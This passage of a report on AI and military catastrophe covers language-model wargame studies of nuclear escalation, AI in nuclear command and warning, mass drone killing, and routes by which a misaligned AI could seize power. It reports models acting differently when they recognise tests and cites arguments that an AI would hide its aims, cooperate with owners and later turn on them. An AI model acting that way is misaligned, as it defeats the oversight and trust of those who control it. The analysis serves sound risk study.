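|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
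| Games won against other models | 67% | 33% | 50% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a lesser attack by GPT-5.2 into an all-out one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Threats worked poorly, since the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

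GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Anyone who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it was a cautious adviser. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he can't be sure the deadline alone caused the change.

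The main weakness of the study is that its rules reward escalation. In each turn, the side that takes the more violent action generally gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that gains enough territory wins. A side that makes a concession therefore loses territory and gets nothing in return, while in a real crisis a concession may end the danger. Nuclear attacks wear down both sides' forces, but dead civilians don't count against the winner. A model playing to win would have good reason to use nuclear weapons, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how often a model would recommend them to a real government.

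The rules cannot fully explain the models' behaviour, however, because all three played by the same rules and behaved differently. Claude repeatedly threatened strategic attack but never carried one out, while GPT-5.2 tried to limit its nuclear strikes to military targets. A government that switched from one company's model to another's might get noticeably different advice without knowing why.

### From a game to a real crisis

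The closest work to a replication is the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI. It has no winner, which avoids Payne's scoring problem. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers asked eight models to recommend one of several fixed options. They varied which country the model was advising and whether extra sentences raised the pressure, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers in total.

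In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, but only 1.9% of the time, and it also most often chose not to escalate at all.

These rates are much lower than Payne's, partly because each of his games offered more chances to use nuclear weapons. His games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one. The remaining difference probably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and the way each side's escalation provoked the other.

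When Jensen and colleagues ran the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Adding sentences about national survival and nuclear strikes made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. Seven of the eight chose them most often when advising North Korea. That may be because the models were predicting what North Korea would do instead of judging what it should do, and a user could easily confuse the two.

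Even the language of the question can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the researcher Touchent gave nine models the last move in a ten-round contest between two invented countries. Only one country had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game without any possibility of retaliation. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds in advance so that only the language varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

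Touchent also noticed that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. They would answer only when the strike was presented as a move in an academic game. This is good evidence that how a model plays a game doesn't straightforwardly predict what it would advise in a war. A model may treat a game as fiction, just as models that recognised safety tests behaved differently in them. But the refusals offer limited protection, because a military user could describe a real decision as an exercise, deliberately or out of habit.

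Better instructions may reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reported that two simple, non-technical changes to Rivera and colleagues' game reduced it substantially. If a few sentences can make a model more peaceful, armed forces could include them in every military system. But if models are this sensitive to wording, other sentences could make them more aggressive, and a frightened official writing a question during a crisis is likely to include some.

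Nobody has published a test of whether such advice changes real leaders' decisions. Leaders have other advisers, and they fear nuclear war in a way that Payne suspects the models do not. So the studies are weak evidence about the chance of war, but better evidence that an AI adviser's recommendation can depend on the model, the wording and luck. A staff officer who can get a different answer by asking again can also keep asking until the AI supports what the commander already wanted to do.

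Kimball worries that a commander given a machine-generated list of options may overlook a more creative solution. Agent Network carries the same risk in conventional targeting.

### Fear for the second strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a surprise attack has destroyed much of its arsenal. States protect this ability mainly by hiding some of their weapons on submarines or on trucks that move around. AI could help an opponent find them by searching satellite images, underwater sound and intercepted messages for patterns that human analysts miss.

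An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to find and destroy almost all of its nuclear weapons at once. Suppose a state has ten hidden launchers and the attacker has probability $q$ of finding and destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one launcher survives is $1-q^{10}$.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that at least one survives |
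|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 10% |

An attacker that destroyed 90% of its enemy's launchers would probably still face retaliation, and one surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. That should deter a sensible government, especially since it could not test the AI in realistic conditions without starting the war. A state with only a few launchers has more to fear from such an attack than the United States or Russia.

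However, the calculation assumes that the launchers fail independently. If a cyberattack blocked the orders to all of them, or a new detection method revealed every submarine of one type, they would fail together and having many launchers would offer little protection. But no published test of AI hacking has involved a nuclear command network, and such networks are usually separate from the internet and have security staff.

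A state might also react dangerously to an ability that its opponent doesn't have. It can count an opponent's missile silos from space, but it can't see how good the opponent's submarine-hunting software is, so it may assume the worst. It could then build more weapons, prepare to launch at the first warning or let lower-ranking officers launch without orders. The last two would protect it against a surprise attack but make an accidental war more likely.

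Missile defence adds to the fear, because a shield that cannot stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) cites the planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, and China's nuclear build-up, the reasons for which remain uncertain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. AI is at most one reason among many for these developments.

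AI can also help states hide their weapons, for instance by planning routes that avoid satellites or designing decoy missile trucks. It is not yet clear whether AI helps the hiding side or the searching side more, and the answer may differ between submarines and missile trucks.

Ordinary weapons can threaten nuclear forces too. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia and used them to hit nuclear-capable bombers, reportedly with some AI guidance. Kimball warns that weapons with AI-enabled targeting could provoke nuclear retaliation by hitting nuclear-related infrastructure, and writes that India launched such an attack during its war with Pakistan in May 2025. Perry World House mentions only that Indian airstrikes reached deep inside Pakistan. Neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons, which is somewhat reassuring, but two cases are too few to show that such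 attacks are safe.

### A decision in minutes

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 or less. Detecting the launch, checking it and reaching the president take up part of that time, and missile crews need several minutes to carry out an order. By common estimates, an American president would have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch before the warheads landed.

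The president would not have to decide that fast, because American submarines could retaliate hours or days later. The pressure to act quickly comes mainly from land-based missiles, which an attack might destroy in their silos. Kimball therefore wants nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation. This would reduce the danger of false alarms whether or not AI was involved, but leaders would have to be willing to lose those missiles.

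The best-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, at a time of great tension with the United States. A new satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He decided this because he didn't fully trust the new system, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

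Petrov kept a false report from reaching leaders who would have had only a few minutes to judge it. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have concluded that the report was false, so it may be an overstatement to say, as people often do, that he alone prevented a nuclear war. His main argument came from outside the warning system, whose sensors could not measure whether an attack with five missiles made sense.

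Two years later the Soviet Union put into service a system that went much further towards automation. Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a surprise attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, it works like this:

1. The leadership switches the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shock waves, flashes and radiation.
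3. If they find such signs and contact with the leadership is lost, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. If those officers decide to act, they launch rockets that fly over the country and transmit orders to the remaining missiles.

Perimeter therefore still relied on people for the last step, although Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version. Perimeter contained no AI in the modern sense. Russian officers have said it still exists, but outsiders cannot check how it works now.

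Perimeter arguably made the world safer, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But if a false signal and a communications failure had coincided in a crisis, a few junior officers with very little information would have had to decide whether to retaliate. States might still be tempted to automate further. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, because people then have less control.

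AI could enter a nuclear command system at four stages.

| Stage | What AI could do | How it could cause a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Distinguish missiles from reflections, decoys and other objects | Reports an attack that isn't happening |
| Analysis | Combine reports and estimate what the opponent intends | Gives leaders a confident summary that omits the doubts |
| Planning | Prepare possible responses within seconds | Offers only military options |
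| Launch | Send the order without a person | Turns an earlier mistake directly into an attack |

No nuclear power is known to have given AI authority to launch, although public debate concentrates on that last stage. AI is more likely to contribute to a war in the first three stages, because governments have practical reasons to use it there and can do so while leaving the final decision to a president.

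### False alarms and better warning

How much difference can a safeguard make? Suppose a country has $f$ serious false alarms a year, and that each has probability $p$ of getting past every safeguard and causing a launch. Over $T$ years the chance of at least one mistaken launch is

$$1-(1-p)^{fT}.$$

With one serious false alarm a year and a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 times, the chance of at least one failure over 30 years is $1-0.999^{30}$, or about 3%. If the safeguard fails once in 100 times, the chance is $1-0.99^{30}$, or about 26%, though either safeguard would look almost perfect to its operators.

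It's hard to judge from history which figure is closer to the truth. Missile warning systems have operated for about 65 years without causing a mistaken launch. But if there had been one serious false alarm a year, and the safeguards had a 1 in 100 chance of failing each time, the chance of avoiding a mistaken launch over those years would still have been 52%. One a year may be too high, since the public record contains only a handful of alarms as serious as Petrov's, though governments have good reason to keep others secret. The formula also treats all alarms alike, but an alarm during a war would be far more dangerous than one in a quiet year.

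The calculation also shows how AI could reduce the risk. If better warning software cut serious false alarms from one a year to one a decade, the risk over 30 years would fall from 3% to 0.3%. Software that recognised reflected sunlight would have prevented the false alarm that Petrov had to judge. Faster analysis could give leaders more of their few minutes to think, and reliable evidence that no attack was under way could calm a crisis. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, accepts that AI improves strategic warning but says it also creates new vulnerabilities. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) lists other possible benefits, in planning, maintenance and human oversight.

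More reliable warning systems may weaken the safeguard of human judgment. Suppose the real chance of a nuclear attack is one in 1,000 a year. If there is one serious false alarm a year, an officer who sees an alarm should think there is about a 0.1% chance that it is real. If there is one false alarm a decade, the chance is about 1%. The officer would be right to take the rarer alarm more seriously, but automation bias could make them more confident than the evidence justifies. Petrov doubted his system partly because it was new, and an officer whose system had been right for ten years would have less reason to doubt it.

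| Serious false alarms | Safeguard fails | Risk of mistaken launch over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | Once in 1,000 | 3% |
| One a year | Once in 100 | 26% |
| One a decade | Once in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| One a decade | Once in 100 | 3% |
| One a decade | Once in 10 | 27% |

AI would therefore make a mistaken launch less likely only if it reduced false alarms by a larger factor than it increased the chance that people would believe one. Nobody knows whether it would. There has never been a large nuclear attack, so engineers have no recordings of one to train or test warning software on and must rely on simulations and missile tests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also points out that nobody can observe how an AI reaches its conclusions. This makes it hard for an officer with only a few minutes to spot an error like the one in Petrov's case, where reflected sunlight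 caused the false alarm.

Any time saved by faster analysis might also disappear, because commanders who know the analysis takes seconds may expect a quicker decision. AI would be safest as an extra check that could cast doubt on an alarm but not raise one, because it could then reduce the false alarms that reach a president without creating new ones. It could still cause a real attack to be dismissed, a risk that states that rely on launching before missiles land would find hard to accept.

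### What nuclear powers have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these statements, which differ considerably in scope.

| State | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
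| United States | 2022, restated in May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | Political control of nuclear weapons, and all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on their use |
| France | 2022, recalled in 2026 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| Russia | 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement |
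| China | 2024 and 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons, and human control of relevant weapons systems |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Response to a UN resolution | Support for the principle |

The best-known statement came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). It mattered because the world's two leading AI powers agreed on little else about nuclear weapons at the time. But it covers only the decision, so a president who ordered a launch because of a false AI warning would still have complied with it.

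The American, British and French wording is better because it includes actions critical to "informing" a decision, which would cover warning and analysis. But requiring a person to be involved does not specify how much that person must know or how much time they must have. SIPRI finds that states share no definition of "human in the loop" or "meaningful human control". Russia has opposed using "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it clearly. Jiang wants a shared definition because, without one, two countries could use identical words to justify different levels of automation.

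These are political statements, and their force depends on later governments. According to Perry World House, states have found it fairly easy to disown the idea of an AI that decides by itself to launch nuclear weapons, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. Congress wrote the principle into American law in the defence act for 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The act describes this as a policy, and it does not bind other countries.

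In September 2026, the two American lawmakers who wrote that provision, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, asked Donald Trump to get Xi to pledge that China would follow the same principle. National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China's pledge on human control of nuclear weapons* notes that their letter did not accuse China of letting AI launch weapons. Xi had already affirmed human control in a joint statement with Biden two years earlier, so the lawmakers seem to have wanted a firmer assurance.

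Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first time the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers had met as a group. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the declaration set out no steps for managing those risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* adds that the leaders promised closer cooperation on AI, among other subjects. Neither account mentions a new pledge on human control.

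A more general effort at the United Nations has made less progress with nuclear-armed states. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that the General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 calling for exclusively human control over nuclear command systems, and that none of these states supported it because they thought its wording too vague. Pravda.Ru is not a strong source, but the reported objection fits the other statements. Nuclear powers readily promise that a person will make the final decision, but they have not agreed on how far AI may shape the information that person sees.

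## Cheap autonomous drones as weapons of mass killing

Some researchers fear that software could turn large numbers of cheap drones into a weapon that kills as many people as a nuclear bomb. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but almost anyone can buy a small drone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known version of this argument.

### The scalability argument

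*Robots in war* (Russell, 2016) compares autonomous weapons with Kalashnikov rifles. A million rifles can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and supporting that many soldiers takes something like a whole state. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to buy and program them. Russell calls such weapons scalable, meaning their owner can do more harm just by having more of them.

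Suppose an attacker has a budget $B$, each drone costs $c$ including delivery, and each has a probability $p$ of killing someone. If $P$ pilots can each fly $n$ drones during the attack, the expected numbers of deaths with and without pilots are

$$K_{\text{piloted}} = p\,\min\left(\frac{B}{c},\; nP\right), \qquad K_{\text{autonomous}} = p\,\frac{B}{c}.$$

The number of available pilots limits how many piloted drones a group can use at once. Autonomous drones remove that limit, so a small group could launch "as many weapons as they can afford", Russell told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). He thought they might launch tens of thousands, or conceivably millions, and kill as many people as a hydrogen bomb. Unlike a bomb, the drones could select victims by ethnicity, sex or age, and would leave no radioactive wasteland.

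In 2017 Russell presented the argument to the public in *Slaughterbots*, a short film funded by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. In the film, a company's chief executive shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises a face, flies up to it and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Swarms of these drones later carry out mass killings. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he wanted to correct a misunderstanding. A senior Pentagon official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world, but his worry was what people would do with them.

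Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, responded within weeks. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published by CNAS, the think tank where he works, he called the film "very much science fiction". He agreed that the technology existed. According to Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he objected to the film's assumptions that governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nothing can stop the drones, that governments cannot keep them from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks.

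For Russell's argument to work, all of the following have to be true:

- The hardware is cheap enough to buy in huge numbers.
- The software recognises people well enough.
- The drones need no operators.
- The attacker can get them to the victims in bulk.
- Defences stop too few of them.
- Somebody who can afford them wants to use them this way.

### Cheap hardware

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who joined Russell in replying to Scharre, has estimated what a drone attack would cost. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke report his figures in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe. If each drone costs $100, half the drones kill one person each and delivery doubles the cost, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. A single North Korean nuclear warhead costs an estimated $18–53 million.

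Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could produce enough drones. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 80,000 military surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made this objection out of date. Ukraine reportedly planned to build more than seven million drones in 2026. According to Dagens' *February status* (2026), Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, believes Russia can make more than 19,000 small video-guided attack drones a day, which is also about seven million a year. The first figure is a plan and the second an estimate of an enemy's capacity, but even a tenth of either would be over 300 times the 2019 forecast for attack drones.

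None of these factories is known to make the drone in the film. Maas and colleagues think very small drones are unlikely to do much more than reconnaissance, because they can't carry enough battery power, computing or explosive. The drones that armies buy by the million are bigger, which makes them easier to notice and stop. They typically cost hundreds of dollars. Russell suggested to the Lords that a lethal drone might one day cost as little as a landmine, about £6, but those used in Ukraine all cost far more.

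### What Ukraine's drones have done

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025. Nearly 240,000 of them killed or critically wounded Russian soldiers, and about 123,000 struck vehicles or other drones. The casualties outnumber the 214,000 or more people killed at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although they include the wounded and occurred over a year instead of two days. According to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026), the 2026 count had passed two million hits and 320,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded by mid-November.

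These figures come from one side in a war, and they could be too low or too high. UNITED24 Media explains that a drone strike on a dugout with seven soldiers inside doesn't count if nobody records the bodies. But units earn points for each verified hit and can exchange them for drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as the checkers will accept.

As a rough test of whether killing scales with the number of drones, the next table compares the ministry's monthly casualty figures for 2026 with its count of hits. The casualty figures come from UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the Defense Forces have struck 302,000* (2026).

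| Month in 2026 | Verified hits | Soldiers killed or wounded | Casualties per 100 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 105,800 | 29,572 | 28 |
| April | 160,730 | 33,961 | 21 |
| July | 226,370 | 30,272 | 13 |
| September | 255,930 | 32,739 | 13 |

Between January and September hits rose 2.4-fold, but casualties rose by only 11%, so most of the extra hits must have been on things other than people. Ukraine may have preferred those targets, or it may have run short of soldiers it could reach, since soldiers under constant attack spread out and stay under cover. The totals don't show which explanation is right. Civilians who don't expect an attack would be much easier to kill than soldiers, but after the first wave they would hide too, so a second wave of the same size would probably kill fewer.

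Killing people with drones has also cost Ukraine far more than Aguirre's estimate. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) reports that the state awarded drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of the year. The ministry's figures for those six months add up to about 181,000 casualties, or roughly $41,000 per casualty, compared with Aguirre's $400 per death. The true difference is smaller, because the money also paid for reconnaissance, destroying vehicles, and drones not yet used.

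At $400 per death, causing the ten million deaths that Sotala counts as a catastrophe would cost $4 billion, which many governments could afford. At $41,000 per death, it would cost $410 billion, more than any country except the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. This hundredfold difference in cost matters more to the argument than whether factories can make enough drones.

### Recognition that need not be reliable

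Russell told Crowder that a slaughterbot would have to work only 90% of the time, and that "even 50 percent would be fine". He is right if the attacker doesn't care who dies. An army that has to spare civilians needs software that rarely mistakes them for soldiers, which is very hard when there are few soldiers among them. But cheap cameras and free programs can already detect people, which is all the software has to do if the attacker wants to kill everybody in a street.

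Picking out a particular person from the air is harder. Russell told the Lords that the Turkish maker of a small attack drone, the Kargu, had advertised it in 2017 as able to hit people autonomously using face recognition. When he raised this at a UN meeting in 2023, Turkey's ambassador called the claim a slander, although Russell had kept copies of the advertisements. Maas and colleagues note that a UN report suggested the Kargu had autonomously attacked retreating soldiers in Libya. There is no publicly known, confirmed case of a drone killing someone because it recognised their face.

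*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign website, warns that such software could select victims by race, ethnicity or religious dress. It would often misidentify people, since appearance is a poor guide to any of these. These errors would do little to protect the targeted group and would add victims from outside it.

### Operators and delivery

People piloted most of the drones that caused the casualties in Ukraine's figures, so drones can cause hundreds of thousands of casualties without much autonomy. They already save a great deal of labour. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that in some sectors at most a dozen Ukrainian soldiers hold five to ten kilometres of front, and that many units are at little more than half strength.

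Russell accepts that an attacker with a few dozen drones may as well fly them by hand, because human pilots are more effective. Autonomy becomes important when many drones have to attack at once, because a pilot can usually fly only one at a time. Pilots are also vulnerable to attack. Syrskyi said Ukrainian forces had targeted about 4,200 Russian drone-operator positions in February 2026.

Without pilots, people still have to store the drones, charge their batteries, repair them, move them within range and launch them. Ukraine has an entire industry and army to do this. Russell's comparison with the Kalashnikov therefore understates how many people a very large attack would need, although the number would still be far below a million.

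Small drones don't fly far, so a foreign attacker has to smuggle them close to the victims. Ukraine says it spent a year and a half preparing its June 2025 attack, in which it used 117 smuggled drones against Russian bombers. If a state's intelligence service needed that long to place 117 drones, placing 100,000 would be very hard to keep secret. A government that attacked people on its own territory would not have to smuggle the drones in.

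### Defences

Scharre thought even chicken wire could stop the film's drones. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he listed jamming, microwave weapons, nets, bullets and other drones as countermeasures, and predicted that people would invest more in defences as the threat grew. Russell had told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasures. A US Navy laser could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time, and defensive drones would have to be waiting almost everywhere someone might attack.

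The war has given each of them some support. Both armies now hang nets over roads and fit cages to vehicles, which supports Scharre's suggestion of chicken wire. Ukraine has also built large numbers of interceptors, drones that destroy other drones. According to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026), they brought down more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types in May. Russia then switched to faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began to shoot down fewer.

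Russia has had similar trouble. It claims to have intercepted 63,933 Ukrainian drones in the first half of 2026, but *Ukrainian drones have struck oil refineries in Russia nearly 200 times* (2026) reports that enough got through to cause a fuel crisis. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says drones account for over 95% of strikes at the front (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Defences therefore make drone attacks more expensive without making them ineffective. If a defence stops nine drones out of ten, each death costs the attacker ten times as much. This could put a massacre beyond an armed group's budget but would be a smaller obstacle to a large state.

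Attacks on Ukrainian cities suggest that drones launched from a distance kill few people relative to their number. Russia launched over 100,000 drones at Ukraine in 2025, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts record huge rise in Russian glide bomb, missile and drone strikes* (2025). The United Nations counted about 2,500 civilians killed there that year by weapons of every kind, or at most one for every 40 drones. But many of the drones were decoys or were aimed at power stations, and an attacker trying to kill as many people as possible would kill more.

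Ukraine also has defences that cities at peace lack. Nicholas Weaver, a computer-security researcher, points out that secret military equipment can't be spread across cities or carried in police cars. He wants governments to pay for research now so that they can produce civilian defences quickly when they need them. Until then, an attack that would fail in Kyiv could succeed in an unprepared city.

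### Willing users

Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce small lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction. Governments have since mass-produced small attack drones, but for use against armies. These drones have still made it easier to attack civilians. A UN inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by hunting civilians around Kherson with small piloted drones, killing nearly 150 people over several months. Russia had a huge drone industry and was willing to kill civilians deliberately, but it didn't use its drones to kill them by the thousand.

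Armed groups have used drones for about a decade. Breaking Defense cites the Islamic State's flying bombs and a 2018 attempt to assassinate Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, with two exploding drones. More recent attacks have been deadlier. In August 2025 a drone helped bring down a police helicopter in Colombia, killing at least 12 officers, and the government blamed a guerrilla group. The next month a drone strike on a mosque in the Sudanese city of El Fasher killed at least 70 people. Local rescuers blamed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that reportedly gets weapons from abroad.

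Scharre and Russell agree on more than their exchange suggests. Scharre wrote that nothing can keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Russell told the Lords that the Islamic State could have converted civilian drones in small numbers but could not have set up a factory to make millions. He fears that groups will get autonomous drones from states' factories, just as some 100 million AK-47 rifles have ended up outside government hands. The attack in El Fasher fits this fear, because governments sometimes arm groups on purpose. But no armed group is known to have launched thousands of autonomous drones, and its suppliers would have good reason not to give it that many.

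### Massacre, assassination, repression and extinction

Drones already make small massacres easier, and a group with a state's support could probably kill hundreds or thousands of people in an unprepared city. A state would be the likely perpetrator of anything larger. Maas and colleagues cite the analyst Zachary Kallenborn's view that swarms could do as much harm as the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, though not as much as most modern nuclear weapons. But a state that wants to kill 100,000 people has other ways to do it. In Rwanda in 1994, people with machetes and small arms murdered well over half a million in about a hundred days. Autonomy would matter most to a government that couldn't find enough willing killers. In the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus says that one could make a case for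 banning small anti-personnel weapons of this kind, but that it's unclear whether they are on a par with weapons of mass destruction.

Assassination is the most likely use and needs the fewest drones. One pilot may be enough, so it doesn't depend on scalability. Autonomy would mainly help the attacker get past jamming and avoid being traced. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that drones can be used anonymously, so an attacker could also frame someone else for the killing. The direct death toll would be small, but the murder of a president during a crisis could start a war.

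Russell's argument applies better to repression than to an attack on another country. A government that turns drones on its own people controls the territory, faces little air defence and can launch the drones over months. Dictators have sometimes fallen because soldiers refused to fire on crowds, but autonomous weapons, as Russell writes, are immune to "bribery or pleas for mercy". A government would still need loyal people to run the machines, but fewer of them. No government is publicly known to have used autonomous drones this way, and Maas and colleagues think researchers have paid too little attention to the possibility.

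Human extinction by drones alone is extremely unlikely. At Aguirre's rate of two drones per death, killing eight billion people would take 16 billion drones. If Ukraine and Russia each made seven million a year, building them would take more than a thousand years. Killing ten million people would take 20 million drones, which they could build in under a year and a half at that pace, but the attacker would still have to deliver them around the world while people hid and fought back. Turchin thinks swarms could become a catastrophic risk only under special conditions, including extremely cheap drones (perhaps under $1 each) and weak defences, and he doubts that they would threaten humanity's existence even then.

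Turchin and Denkenberger likewise consider drones more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe alone. They expect an arms race and see fewer barriers to escalation than with nuclear weapons. Their view fits the evidence from Ukraine, where drones have caused enormous losses among soldiers but have not suddenly killed civilians on the scale of a nuclear attack. The number of drones matters much less for this indirect risk, because a few dozen of unknown origin could start a nuclear war if they hit a nuclear base at the wrong moment.

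## Whether control of weapons would let a limited AI or a small group seize power

To seize power, an AI or a group of people has to defeat or win over everyone who would resist, and then keep its own forces running. Killing thousands of people with drones doesn't achieve this by itself. In most scenarios where an AI seizes power, it has to be extremely capable because it starts with no weapons. If armies put AI in charge of their weapons, it would need much less capability.

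### Weapons as a substitute for ability

In one well-known scenario, a superintelligent AI invents microscopic robots and uses them to disarm every state. In Karnofsky's version, huge numbers of human-level copies develop weapons and build them in secret. In both scenarios, the AI has to design a weapon, obtain materials, manufacture the weapon in quantity and stay hidden throughout. An AI that already commands an army's drones and missiles can skip most of this, because people have already done the work. It can therefore be dangerous at a lower level of capability, as in Sotala's example of the nuclear arsenal.

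Access to weapons would replace only some of the abilities a limited AI needs to seize power. The AI would still have to pick a good moment, hide its intentions until then and defeat the forces it doesn't control. It could therefore cause a catastrophe long before it could govern a country.

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an ambitious AI would want weapons as an instrumental goal, meaning only as a way to achieve its final aim, whatever that was. If it aimed to protect everyone on earth, for example, its owners, a hostile state or another AI could stop it. It would therefore have reason to gain power over all of them first, which would require the ability to kill or coerce them. They add that such an AI might never disarm, because it could always imagine another enemy.

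Turchin and Denkenberger also explain how an AI could get weapons without stealing them. An AI that revolts early makes enemies of its owners and has to escape from them while improving itself. An AI that cooperates gets its owners' money and protection, and their help if it breaks down. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that an AI working with a military that wants dominance would outpace one that has to fight its creators. The cooperating AI could still turn on the military after winning.

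This argument applies only to systems with far-reaching, long-term aims, which the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not appear to have. The chapter also expected that well-funded militaries would probably build the first such systems, which looks doubtful now that commercial companies have built the leading models and armed forces buy access to them. But the chapter acknowledged that companies were ahead, and warned that governments might take over their research once its military value became clear.

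### Four routes to control

An AI or a small group could gain control of weapons in four ways. Each depends on how an army has deployed its machines, who can give them orders, who can communicate with them and who keeps them supplied.

| Route | Deployment | Loyalty | Communications | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in command software | The AI can order attacks without a person's approval | It has aims of its own and hides them | It can still reach the weapons after people notice | Somebody or something keeps rearming them |
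| Attacker who captures a fleet | Many weapons accept remote orders or updates | They obey whoever controls the network | The owner can't cut the attacker off | The attacker can rearm them, or needs only one strike |
| One fault in many weapons | Many weapons run the same software | No disloyalty needed | The fault spreads before anyone can recall them | Enough for one attack |
| Coup with obedient machines | Machines do the work of soldiers and police | They obey a few people even against the law | The plotters control the network | Workers keep the machines running |

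### A misaligned system in command software

By December 2026, no government had publicly described a command system that could order attacks by a whole force without human approval. The Pentagon's Agent Network gives commanders options, while each autonomous drone in Ukraine chooses only its own targets. On loyalty, the incidents of 2026 show that models sometimes exceed their limits, but not that any model has a lasting aim of its own.

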